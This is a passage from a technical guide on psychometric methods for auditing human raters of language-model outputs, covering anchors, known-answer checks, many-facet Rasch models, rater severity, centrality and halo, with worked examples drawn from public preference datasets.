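An easy way to create a common set is to choose anchor responses, have them scored in advance, for instance by an expert panel, and mix them into every rater's work. Giving raters the same anchors again later also tests for drift.

Anchors should cover the whole scale, because a rater may be harsh only on good responses. Myford and Wolfe's *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* compared recorded performances as links between raters and found that low-scoring ones gave the least stable links. Performances of uneven quality were harder to rate but linked raters better than consistent ones did. A developer who picks only clear-cut anchors may therefore get weaker links.

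In hidden repeats, a rater sees the same item twice, preferably in different sessions. Repeats measure the rater's consistency but don't link the rater to other raters. For comparisons, it helps to swap the order of the responses in half of the repeats. A rater who changes their choice more often in the swapped repeats than in the unswapped ones is responding to position. Raters who remember their earlier answer will look more consistent than they are, so items with distinctive responses are poor choices for repeats.

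A project that mainly collects comparisons also needs some absolute ratings to estimate severity, and the anchor set is a good place to collect them. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated both responses before choosing between them, and the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. The correlation may be partly due to annotators trying to be consistent with the ratings they had just given. Collecting ratings and comparisons in separate sessions would avoid this.

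### Attention checks and known answers

An attention check contains an instruction such as "select the first option". It catches people who don't read at all, but it looks different from ordinary work, so a careless rater can spot it and pay attention only then. Passing is also weak evidence of how well someone makes harder judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who passed attention checks still rated similar content inconsistently.

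A known-answer question looks like any other comparison, but the developer already knows which response is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, chose such questions by taking the pairs on which an existing reward model was most certain. They tested 90 annotators, some with these questions and others with attention checks, and compared those who got every check right with those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in accuracy on ordinary comparisons when the checks were known-answer questions than when they were attention checks.

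The existing reward model supplies the answers, so its biases can carry over to the answer key. If it overvalues length, annotators who don't will fail. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the selected questions. Pairs in which one response contains a checkable factual error are safer. Known-answer questions also have to be easy, so they detect carelessness better than severity or unusual preferences.

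Raters shouldn't have to get every question right to pass. A careful annotator who agrees with the answer key 95% of the time will miss at least one of 20 questions 64% of the time. If the pass mark is 15, this annotator will almost always pass, while someone who guesses will pass about 2% of the time. Liu and colleagues show that annotators who earn a bonus for passing have a reason to make only enough effort to pass, so adding questions helps less than you would expect from ordinary statistics.

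### What public datasets offer

Few public datasets document all of these elements. "Unconfirmed" marks details to check in the data files before planning an analysis around them.

| Dataset | Response format | Rater identifiers | Ratings per response or pair | Repeats | Timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation | Comparisons; 1–7 ratings on four attributes | Yes | One for many news summaries; two or more for 371 | Unconfirmed | None in the example records, but batch labels |
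| HelpSteer2 | Five-point ratings on five attributes; preferences with strength | Unconfirmed | Usually 3–5 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| HelpSteer3 | Preferences with strength | Unconfirmed | 3–5 before filtering | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| PRISM | Ratings up to 100 in live conversations | Yes | Usually one | Some, apparently by chance | Yes |
| PluriHarms | 0–100 ratings of how harmful prompts are | Yes | Nearly 100 on the prompts checked | No identical ones | Unconfirmed |
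| MultiPref | Preferences with strength, also for three attributes | Yes | Four | Unconfirmed | Time spent; dates unconfirmed |
| DICES | Safety ratings of chatbot conversations | Unconfirmed | Many; number unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The fields for the summarisation data come from the documentation for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). A re-uploaded copy of PRISM, *prism alignment*, has user identifiers and times. The PluriHarms details come from Ghafouri and colleagues, who examined repeated and similar items in both PluriHarms and PRISM. The MultiPref details come from *ResponseRank* (2025), a study that trained reward models on the dataset, not from MultiPref's own documentation. The DICES row is provisional.

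MultiPref looks promising for studying individual raters, because 227 annotators made about 42,000 judgements, or roughly 184 each. *HelpSteer3-Preference* averages only 19 to 32 judgements per annotator. PRISM has participant identifiers and timestamps, but participants held their own conversations, so they rarely rated the same response.

Two or more raters scored 371 of the OpenAI news summaries, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish modelled the 19 summary sources separately, which leaves only about 20 shared summaries per source. Linking 15 raters through pairs takes at least 14 shared summaries. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they received. A rater who happened to get articles that were hard to summarise could therefore look severe in all 19 fits, so finding the same severe raters across fits is weaker evidence of real severity than it seemed.

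### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose 20 raters can give 100 ratings each, and severity and random error both have a standard deviation of one point. The last column shows the typical error in the estimated quality difference between two new responses scored by different raters.

| Use of the 2,000 ratings | New responses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One rating each, no correction | 2,000 | 2.0 |
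| One rating each, corrected by each rater's average | 2,000 | 1.4 |
| 5 anchors for every rater, then one rating each | 1,900 | 1.5 |
| 20 anchors for every rater, then one rating each | 1,600 | 1.4 |
| Two raters for each response | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| All 20 raters for each response | 100 | 0.3 |

Correcting by each rater's average requires no extra ratings and works about as well as using anchors, but only if responses were assigned to raters at random. Five anchors protect against uneven assignment and use 5% of the budget. Going from 5 to 20 anchors improves the comparison only slightly, because most of the remaining error comes from having one rating per response. Two raters per response are better for a test set, where individual scores matter. For training, a reward model can average out random errors across similar responses, so collecting more new prompts may be better even though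 the scores are noisier.

For a project of 10,000 judgements, most of them comparisons, the same 20 raters could make 500 each. A reasonable starting point for each rater would be 20 anchor ratings, 25 hidden repeats, 20 known-answer questions and 50 pairs that another rater has also judged. That leaves 7,700 judgements across the project for new pairs. If a rater gives the same answer on repeats 80% of the time, 25 repeats estimate that rate with a standard error of 8 percentage points. This is precise enough to identify a rater who is guessing, but not to rank the careful raters.

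## Estimating severity and scale use with Rasch models

Subtracting each rater's average assumes that all raters saw equally good responses. It also shifts all of that rater's scores by the same amount, even though a harsh rater has little room to mark down a terrible response. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, uses linked ratings to estimate response quality and rater severity together. In this model, severity affects scores less near the ends of the scale.

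### The model and a worked example

The model treats a rating as a series of steps up the scale. Take a response with quality r, an attribute with difficulty d and a rater with severity s. The log odds that the rater gives score k rather than the score just below it are

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = r − d − s − τ_k

An attribute has a high difficulty if responses rarely score well on it. The threshold τ_k is the difficulty of moving up to score k from the score just below it. Severity is the offset b_j from the earlier equation with its sign reversed, so harsh raters now have positive values. Every term is in logits, the units of log odds, so adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

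Suppose scores run from 0 to 3, the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1, the response has a quality of 1 and the attribute has a difficulty of 0. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log odds of the three steps are 2, 1 and 0. Their running totals, starting at 0 for the lowest score, are 0, 2, 3 and 3. Raising e to each total gives 1, 7.39, 20.09 and 20.09, and dividing each of these by their sum gives the probabilities of the four scores. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log odds are 1, 0 and −1, and the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

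| Score | Probability, severity 0 | Probability, severity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 13% |
| 1 | 15% | 37% |
| 2 | 41% | 37% |
| 3 | 41% | 13% |
| Expected score | 2.22 | 1.50 |

The extra logit of severity lowers this response's score by 0.72 points. It would lower the score of a response with a quality of 4 by only 0.08 points, from 2.95 to 2.87, because both raters almost always give such a response a 3.

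Analysts often convert the results back into fair scores, which are the scores the model predicts a rater of average severity would give. The Council of Europe guide analyses a writing test with 18 raters, whose severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits despite extensive training. One examinee was scored by the two harshest raters and averaged 4.33 on a scale from 2 to 5. The fair score was 4.84, which would have raised the final grade by one level. Using fair scores would have changed the grades of 17% of examinees.

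The two harshest raters gave the same grade to 60% of the essays they both marked. One of them gave the same grade as a very lenient rater on only 24% of the essays they shared. Two raters can therefore agree often simply because they are equally harsh.

### Fitting the model

Software searches for the values that make the recorded ratings most probable. At those values, each rater's scores add up to the total the model predicts. Suppose a rater's scores for responses of quality 1 average 1.50 and the current severity estimate is 0. The model predicts an average of 2.22, so the software raises the severity until the two averages match, which happens at a severity of 1. It adjusts the estimates for responses, attributes and thresholds in the same way, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing. The totals include only the ratings that raters gave, so no rater has to score everything.

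The software also needs a zero point. The guide's analysis sets the average severity, the average attribute difficulty and the sum of the thresholds to zero, and does not constrain quality. A rater with a severity of 0 is therefore as severe as the average rater in this group.

A response that gets the top score from everyone has no finite quality estimate, because a higher quality always makes those scores more probable. In the writing test, nine examinees got the top score throughout and nine others got the lowest. Analysts can leave these examinees out or use a prior distribution that pulls their estimates towards the average.

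When each response has only a few ratings, estimating thousands of qualities alongside the severities can bias the severities. One solution is to remove quality from the calculation, using the same algebra that removed severity from comparisons. If two raters judge one response as pass or fail and exactly one of them passes it, the odds that it was the first are

e^(r − s₁) / e^(r − s₂) = e^(s₂ − s₁)

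In a Rasch model, if exactly one of two raters passes a response, the probability that it was the more lenient rater depends only on the difference between their severities, whatever the response's quality. For raters with severities of 0 and 1 logits, that probability is 73%. McGrane's guide to the R package *rasch* describes software that extends this idea to scales with more than two categories. In its simulated example, five raters score 60 people on four items, and the raters' severity estimates have standard errors of 0.08 to 0.10 logits.

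The standard error of a rater's severity is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the summed variances of that rater's scores. In the worked example the variance of a score is 0.60, so 100 such ratings give a standard error of 0.13 logits and 25 give 0.26. The same formula applies to a response, where four scores give a standard error of 0.65 logits and a single score gives 1.3. The model can therefore estimate a rater's severity precisely even when its estimates for individual responses are very imprecise.

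### Infit, outfit and separation

A harsh rater can be perfectly consistent, so the model has separate statistics for consistency. For each rating, let x be the actual score, e the expected score and w the variance that the model expects. The standardised residual is z = (x − e) / √w. Two statistics summarise a rater's residuals:

outfit = average of z²

infit = sum of (x − e)² / sum of w

Both are about 1 for a rater whose ratings vary as much as the model predicts. Values above 1 mean that the ratings are more erratic than predicted.

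A few very unexpected ratings can raise outfit sharply. Suppose a rater gives 99 ratings that fit the model, like those in the worked example, and one score of 1 to a response with a quality of 4. That one score raises outfit from 1 to about 1.8, but infit only to about 1.06. A high outfit with a normal infit may therefore come from a single misclick, while a high infit usually means that the rater is erratic throughout.

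Values below 1 mean that the ratings are too predictable. The Council of Europe guide lists centrality, halo and raters who consult each other as possible causes. It cites Linacre's rule that values from 0.5 to 1.5 are usable, and a stricter range of about 0.7 to 1.3 that other researchers prefer.

Separation reliability is the share of the variance in estimated severities that is not estimation error. It was 0.98 in the writing test. A high value means that the raters clearly differ in severity, so it is not a good sign, as it is for most reliability statistics. Separation reliability also rises with the number of ratings, so it can be high even when raters differ little. If true severities have a standard deviation of only 0.2 logits and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, separation reliability is 0.94, although 0.2 logits moves a score in the worked example by at most 0.16 points.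 Severities expressed in score points are a better guide to whether they matter.

### Thresholds and centrality

The basic model gives all raters the same thresholds, so it can't show that some raters avoid the ends of the scale. A common extension replaces τ_k with τ_jk, so each rater j has separate thresholds.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used this version for the OpenAI news summaries, but they describe centrality in two conflicting ways. They first say that raters who avoid high or low scores have thresholds close together. They then say that centrality is indicated by a large standard deviation of the thresholds, which would mean the thresholds are far apart.

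The model itself shows which is right. Let a rater's thresholds be −h, 0 and h, and take a response whose quality equals the rater's severity plus the attribute's difficulty. The log odds of the three steps are h, 0 and −h, so the totals for the four scores are 0, h, h and 0. The probability of one of the two middle scores is therefore

e^h / (1 + e^h)

This rises with h, so wide spacing between thresholds indicates centrality. *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation* (Uto and Ueno) gives the general rule that a score becomes more probable as the thresholds on either side of it move apart.

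| Thresholds | Standard deviation | Chance of a middle score | Expected scores for qualities −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 0, 3 | 3 | 95% | 1.16 and 1.84 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.78 and 2.22 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.51 and 2.49 |
| 3, 0, −3 | 3 | 5% | 0.17 and 2.83 |

The second statement is correct as long as the thresholds are in ascending order. The rater in the last row of the table has the same standard deviation as the rater in the first row, but hardly ever uses the middle of the scale. An analyst who looks only at the standard deviation would mistake this rater's strong extremity for strong centrality.

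Thresholds can also be asymmetrical. A rater with thresholds of −1, 0 and 3 is reluctant only to give the top score. On average, this rater scores a response with a quality of 2 0.52 points lower than a rater with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 would, but the gap is only 0.04 points for a response with a quality of −1. Under a model with common thresholds, the rater would appear moderately severe on every response. In simulations for *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, ignoring such threshold differences biased the estimates of both overall severity and the thresholds.

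Estimating separate thresholds for each rater takes a lot of data. The Council of Europe guide cites Linacre's advice of at least 30 ratings per rater and 10 per score. On a seven-point scale, this means at least 70 ratings per rater, even if they are spread evenly over the scale. Raters who mostly give 6s and 7s would need many more.

Raters can also be harsh on one attribute and generous on another, which the model can represent with an extra term for each combination of rater and attribute. In the writing test, 18.5% of the 54 combinations differed noticeably from what the rater's overall severity predicted, whereas chance would produce about 5%. Correcting for a single severity per rater would have adjusted some of those scores by the wrong amount. Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations* distinguishes between reporting these interactions after fitting the basic model and including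 them in the fit, which also changes the other estimates.

### The news summaries

The OpenAI data in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's study contain 6,312 ratings by 15 raters, who scored summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 policies, the study's name for ways of producing a summary. Seventeen policies were versions of language models, one was human writing and one copied the first three sentences of the article.

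The raters did not agree well. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. They attribute the low values to the large number of 7s, which makes agreement by chance more likely. This explains part of the result, since raters gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time. But another 22.6% of accuracy scores were more than one point apart, so raters often disagreed seriously about whether a summary matched its article.

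Rater 10 appeared both severe and central, with very widely spread thresholds for many policies. This rater also gave 7s less readily than the rest of the group, which supports the diagnosis of centrality. The exact estimates are shaky, however, because each policy was fitted separately, with an average of about 22 ratings per rater. Even if each rating covers all four attributes, that leaves about 88 scores per rater to estimate thresholds on a seven-point scale whose lower half most raters seldom used. If a rater never gives a particular score, the estimates of the adjacent thresholds can move towards infinity, which also raises the thresholds' standard deviation.

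In the new ranking, two human-feedback models overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. By raw mean, the better of the two had ranked third among the language models, behind T5 and a model trained on human-written news summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient raters had made some policies look better than they were, and that harsh or central raters had made others look worse.

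This conclusion holds only if the 19 separate fits share a zero point. Suppose policy X's summaries average 1 in quality and policy Y's average 0, and the same raters, whose severity averages 0, score both. The estimates depend on what the software sets to zero in each fit.

| Set to zero in each fit | Average quality, X | Average quality, Y | Average severity in X's fit | Average severity in Y's fit |
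|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average quality | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If average severity is fixed at zero, the policies' quality estimates are comparable as long as the same raters scored both policies and were equally harsh each time. Fixing average quality at zero instead attributes X's entire advantage to rater leniency. Any remaining differences between the policies' average quality estimates would then be artefacts.

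The study reports no common anchor for the fits. It attributes the top policy's rise to the severity of its raters. But if average severity were set to zero in every fit, no policy's raters could look severe as a group. If average quality were set to zero instead, they could look severe, but the ranking would be meaningless. The fits could also be anchored by fixing the same rater's severity in each, but this would require that rater to be equally harsh on every policy, and the study found that raters' estimated severity varied by policy.

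There are also signs that severity was not the main reason for the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they received, so each policy should have had a similar mix of harsh and lenient raters, and severity should have lowered all the raw means by similar amounts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a model without rater parameters, and one human-feedback model had already moved up to second place there, so part of the change came from something other than severity, possibly the separate fits themselves.

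A better test would fit all the summaries together, with one severity per rater, and then average the estimated qualities for each policy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried adding policy as a separate facet but couldn't estimate it. One likely reason is that each summary belongs to only one policy, so adding a constant to a policy's effect and subtracting it from the quality of all its summaries leaves every prediction unchanged. Averaging after a joint fit avoids this problem because it needs no policy parameter.

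Researchers who fit separate models to human and AI raters, as in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), would need a common zero point before comparing the two groups' severities.

Even a sound ranking would not show that the corrections improve reward models. OpenAI collected these ratings to evaluate finished policies, using articles outside the reward model's training data. The reward model learned from comparisons between summaries, where a rater's severity cancels out. Differences in severity would matter more for a reward model trained on ratings.

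### Safety ratings in DICES

DICES is a public dataset of chatbot safety ratings. In its 350-conversation version, all 123 raters judged every conversation, so linkage is complete. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, randomly sampled five raters and 100 conversations. The raters had answered six questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar faults with "no", "unsure" or "yes", which the team coded as 0, 1 and 2.

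Rater severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. On a yes-or-no question, that 2.49-logit gap could mean that one rater answers "yes" 78% of the time and another 22%. Each rater was self-consistent, with infit values between 0.89 and 1.16, but pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time.

The word "severe" is misleading here because a high score means harm. The rater with the highest severity saw almost no harm in any conversation, and most people would call that lenient towards the chatbot. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to hate speech with the same convention, so its severe raters are those who label less speech as hateful. Corrections to safety data are easy to misread without first checking which end of the scale is bad.

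Niu and colleagues also report that the five raters fall into at least ten distinct levels of severity, which is impossible. The statistic behind this claim measures the spread of the severities in units of their standard error, so it shows that the five estimates are precise but doesn't count groups of raters.

"Unsure" was not the most probable answer at any level of harm. In a model with three scores, this happens when the two thresholds are equal or in reverse order, so raters tended to go straight from "no" to "yes". Niu and colleagues suggest dropping "unsure" or defining it better.

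The six questions also don't seem to measure one thing, which is a more serious problem. Separate factor analyses suggested three dimensions, and a single factor fitted badly. A rater who worries about political content but not about misinformation then has no single severity that applies to both. The team also takes a slightly negative average correlation between the residuals (−0.14) as a sign that raters saw some harms as opposites. This is weak evidence. Because the model fits each conversation's total score, when one question's residual is positive, the others tend to be negative. With six questions, an average correlation of about −0.2 is normal even when they all measure the same thing.

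Niu and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects legitimate differences in how people see harm. That may be true, but their model would give the same severities if some raters had misunderstood the instructions.

### When several ratings share one response

The main objection to the many-facet Rasch model is that it can overstate precision, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the ratings together as if each rating were independent evidence. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) raises this objection about estimates for examinees. If ten raters mark one essay, they all see the same lucky topic or bad opening paragraph. Their marks give a lot of information about the essay but less about how well its author usually writes.

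The equivalent for language models is estimating a chatbot's quality from its responses. Suppose a chatbot answers ten prompts, the quality of its answers varies with a standard deviation of one point, and each rating has a random error of one point. The table compares the true standard error of the chatbot's average with the one calculated by treating all the ratings as independent.

| Raters per answer | True standard error | Standard error if all ratings were independent |
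|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Adding raters can't bring the true standard error below 0.32, because there are still only ten answers, but the estimated standard error keeps falling towards zero. Patz and colleagues cite simulations in which the estimated standard errors were already clearly too small with two raters per item.

The hierarchical rater model places an ideal score between the examinee's ability and the ratings. This is the score that an unbiased and perfectly reliable rater would give the piece of work. The examinee's ability determines the probability of each ideal score, and each rater then reports the ideal score with some error. A rater's severity moves the reported scores down, and unreliability spreads them out. Suppose the ideal score is 2, and a rater's reports centre 0.8 below it with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a scale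 from 0 to 3, this rater gives a 1 about 73% of the time and the ideal 2 only 22% of the time. All the ratings of one piece of work share its ideal score, so extra raters make that score more certain but do not add new pieces of work.

In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, Linacre replies that the right model depends on the raters' role. If they are independent experts with their own perspectives, each one adds information, and the many-facet model is appropriate. If they are all supposed to produce the same true score, additional ratings only check the scoring. Linacre concedes that real raters are usually told to fill both roles. He also finds a flaw in the hierarchical model's second stage, where a very lenient rater's most probable score can lie above the top of the scale. Ignoring such impossible scores makes lenient raters look more lenient than they are.

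The objection matters less for reward models than for exams, because a reward model scores individual responses. If r is the quality of one response, ten raters provide more evidence about it than one, apart from any bias they share. The objection applies in full when a developer uses the ratings to rank chatbots or to say how certain the ranking is. It also applies when one rater scores several attributes of the same response, because one overall impression may influence all the scores.

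A drawback of the hierarchical model, as Uto and Ueno point out, is that it needs an ideal score for every piece of work, so the number of unknowns grows with the data. With one rating per response, as in much preference data, the model has little information to distinguish an unusual response from an unusual rating. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that the hierarchical model consistently outperformed a standard test model, but that model had no rater parameters, so the result doesn't show an advantage over the many-facet model. They also found that a second rating reduced the harm from rater effects.

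### Raters who differ in reliability

The many-facet model also assumes that all raters follow quality equally closely. Generalised models drop this assumption by multiplying the log odds by a rater reliability parameter a_j:

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = a_j (r − d − s_j − τ_jk)

Uto and Ueno's version also gives each task its own multiplier. A rater with a reliability of 0.4 and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 has expected scores of 1.09 and 1.91 for responses with qualities of −1 and 1. These are close to the central rater's averages in the threshold table (1.16 and 1.84), but the unreliable rater gives the better response a 0 or a 3 about 44% of the time, compared with 9% for the central rater. Telling the two raters apart therefore requires the full distribution of scores, not just the averages.

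Uto and Ueno tested the model on simulated data with 30 examinees, five tasks and ten raters, replacing half of some raters' ratings with random ones. With 20% of raters affected, the typical error in estimated ability was 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a many-facet model with separate thresholds. With 60% affected, the errors were 0.18 and 0.26. The gains are moderate partly because each examinee had 50 ratings, which average out much of the noise under either model.

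They also asked ten students to mark real essays in prescribed ways. The model recovered the instructions to be harsh, be generous or favour certain scores. The researchers had expected it to identify three students who spent at most 15 seconds on each essay as unreliable, but it did not. A reliability parameter may therefore fail to detect people who rush, perhaps because a quick impression is often enough to tell a good essay from a bad one.

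Supporters of Rasch models object that severity loses its simple meaning once reliability varies. The rater with a reliability of 0.4 scores good responses lower than an average rater would and bad ones higher, so we can't call this rater simply harsh or lenient. *Rating the Raters* explains that in the Rasch tradition the data should fit the model, so misfitting ratings are a reason to investigate the rater rather than add parameters. This makes sense for an exam board that can retrain its markers. A developer with a finished dataset has more reason to use the generalised model, if it predicts held-out ratings better.

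Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, use this approach and also address the independence objection. Their model gives each combination of examinee and item its own deviation, shared by all raters, which serves much the same purpose as the ideal score without needing a separate stage. Another term allows a rater to be unusually harsh or generous to a particular examinee, and further terms let rating behaviour change over time. Mignemi and colleagues advise against estimating the distribution of rater characteristics from only about five raters.

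### When a mixed-effects model is enough

A linear mixed-effects model is simpler than any of these and is available in most statistical software. It treats the score itself as a sum:

score = overall mean + response effect + attribute effect + rater effect + error

The response and rater effects are random, so the model assumes they come from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. This produces partial pooling, which pulls estimates based on few ratings more strongly towards the average. Suppose severities have a standard deviation of half a point and single scores vary by one point for other reasons. A rater who seems one point harsh after four ratings gets an estimated severity of 0.5, and one who seems equally harsh after 100 ratings gets 0.96. The response effect also accounts for several ratings of the same response, which the basic many-facet model does not do when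 used to compare chatbots.

This is enough when the scale has many points, few scores fall at its ends, raters use similar ranges, and the developer mainly wants to remove differences in average severity. Ratings from 0 to 100 often suit it. It is also safer when raters have given too few scores to estimate their thresholds.

The model works less well for data like the news summaries, where raters gave so many 7s, because it would add the same amount to all of a harsh rater's scores, although severity hardly affects the scores of the best responses. An ordinal mixed-effects model solves this by keeping the random effects and predicting the log odds of each score. If it uses the log odds between adjacent scores, it is a many-facet Rasch model with random effects for raters and responses. Fitting it to all 19 policies at once, with an effect for each policy and random effects for summaries,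 articles and raters, would put the policies on one scale and show whether the human-feedback models really overtake T5.

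## Detecting and reducing halo

The Rasch models above treat a rater's scores for accuracy, coherence and coverage as separate evidence about a response. If the rater's overall impression influences every score, the scores contain much less information than they appear to.

Suppose a chatbot is asked why the sky is blue and answers, in an elegant, confident sentence, that the sky reflects the oceans. A careful rater gives the answer 7 for fluency and 1 for factual accuracy. Another rater enjoys the prose and gives it 7 for fluency and 4 for accuracy. Both raters read the same false claim, so the three extra points for accuracy are halo.

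In *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, Eckes and Jin (2022) describe three ways halo can arise. A rater may form a general impression, be swayed by one striking feature, or fail to understand how the attributes differ. Better definitions of the attributes should mainly help with the last.

### Why raw correlations prove nothing

Good responses tend to be good in several ways at once, so attributes can be correlated even when raters add no halo. Psychometricians sometimes call this correlation "true halo" and the part that raters add "illusory halo".

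Suppose accuracy and fluency each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of ρ. If a rater's general impression adds the same amount to both scores, with a variance of h, and there is no other error, the observed correlation is

(ρ + h) / (1 + h)

An observed correlation of 0.6 could come from a true correlation of 0.6 with no halo or a true correlation of 0.2 with h = 1, so we can't tell how much halo there is from the observed correlation alone. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* reports an experiment in which people rated sets of videotapes. The true correlations between attributes varied widely across the sets, but only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations between the ratings.

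Low correlations between criteria don't rule out halo. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that most pairs of criteria in human ratings of machine-generated text correlated below 0.5, although fluency and adequacy reached 0.69 in machine translation. If accurate answers tend to be harder to read, the true correlation between accuracy and readability is negative, and halo could raise the observed correlation to zero.

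### Correlations in the HelpSteer data

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets contain ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) defines correctness as including all relevant facts without errors, and coherence as consistency and clarity of expression. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
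| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

*HelpSteer2* suggests that stronger models now write coherently nearly all the time, so factual accuracy matters more for helpfulness. The claim about coherence is well supported. Coherence varied less in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, which lowers its correlation with anything, yet one extra point of coherence went with 0.97 more points of helpfulness, up from 0.81. The rise in correctness's correlation with helpfulness may have another cause. HelpSteer used one annotator per response and HelpSteer2 used at least three, and averaging ratings reduces random error, which raises correlations.

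Averaging can't explain all of the 0.94 correlation between mean helpfulness and mean correctness. After filtering, agreement between two annotators was about 0.79 (weighted kappa) for both attributes. If we treat this as the reliability of one rating, the mean of three ratings has a reliability of 0.92. If errors on the two attributes were independent, their means could not correlate above 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The higher observed correlation therefore suggests that annotators made related errors on the two attributes.

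Halo may not explain all of those errors, since an annotator who overlooks a false claim will honestly rate the response as both correct and helpful. Helpfulness is also almost a general impression by definition, so a pair such as correctness and coherence would be a better test of halo.

Neither paper reports that correlation, but it can be estimated from the HelpSteer figures. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (0.8525²) of the variance in helpfulness, and adding the other three attributes raises this only to 73.0%. Coherence correlates at 0.63 with helpfulness, so it can add this little only if it largely duplicates correctness. The correlation between the two must be roughly 0.7 to 0.8. That is high for attributes meant to separate facts from clarity, but it doesn't prove halo, because a garbled answer may also leave out facts.

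### Correlating the residuals

A better diagnostic removes overall quality first and looks at what remains.

1. Fit the many-facet Rasch model, with its terms for quality, attribute and rater.
2. Take the standardised residual of every rating, as for infit and outfit.
3. For each rater, correlate the residuals for one attribute with those for another, across all the responses the rater scored. Repeat this for every pair of attributes.
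4. Compare the results with what the same analysis would give without halo.

A rater who likes a response will score it higher than expected on every attribute, and one who dislikes it will score it lower than expected on all of them. Both reactions produce positive correlations between the attribute scores.

Fitting each response's total score pushes these correlations below zero, so zero is the wrong baseline here, as it was for the DICES safety questions. With N scores per response and independent errors, the expected correlation is about −1/(N − 1).

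The next table shows the average correlation between one rater's residuals on four attributes. The general impression has half the variance of the random error in a single score, and the attributes differ only in difficulty.

| Raters per response | No halo | Each rater has a separate impression | All raters share one impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
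| 5 | −0.05 | 0.26 | −0.05 |

When each response has only one rater, the model attributes the rater's overall impression to the quality of the response, so the residuals don't reveal halo. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report an average residual correlation of −0.21 for the news summaries and conclude that dependence between the attributes was limited. But many of those summaries had only one rater, and for them the correlation would have been negative with or without halo. Their largest positive value, 0.35, is also much more striking when compared with a baseline of −0.33 than with zero.

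The last column is the more serious problem. If every rater adds three points to the accuracy score of fluent nonsense, and similar amounts to its other scores, the model rates the response as good. Agreement between raters doesn't rule out halo or any other shared bias. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly, yet their ratings showed halo.

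When at least two raters score each response, we don't need to calculate a baseline. We can instead correlate Rater 1's residuals for accuracy with Rater 2's residuals for fluency on the same responses. True links between the two attributes affect this correlation as much as they affect the correlation within Rater 1's scores, but Rater 1's personal impressions can't raise it. In the two-rater example with separate impressions, the correlation is 0.11 within a rater and −0.33 between raters. Without halo, both would be −0.14.

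These correlations need a fair amount of data. With 100 responses, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, and 15 raters with six pairs of attributes produce 90 correlations, so a few will look large by chance. If the number of raters varies between responses, the analyst can simulate ratings from the fitted model, refit the model to them, and repeat this many times to find the range of correlations to expect without halo.

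### When halo looks like a good fit

Before fitting a Rasch model, analysts usually check that the attributes measure one thing. One common check is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between attributes. Strong halo makes this check easier to pass. If halo raises the correlations among four attributes from 0.2 to 0.6, alpha rises from 0.50 to 0.86.

Halo also improves the fit of a one-factor model, because one impression affects all of a rater's scores. The news summaries had an average alpha of 0.85 and a near-perfect one-factor fit, which could mean that the summaries differed in one underlying quality or that each rater formed one overall opinion of each summary. In the second case, the model would overstate its precision. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point and the impression has half the variance of that error, as before.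 The mean of one rater's four scores then has a standard error of 0.87, but a model that ignores the impression would give 0.5.

Infit and outfit can't show conclusively whether a rater's scores contain halo. Eckes and Jin explain that halo pushes them below 1 when the attributes are about equally difficult, and above 1 when the difficulties vary widely.

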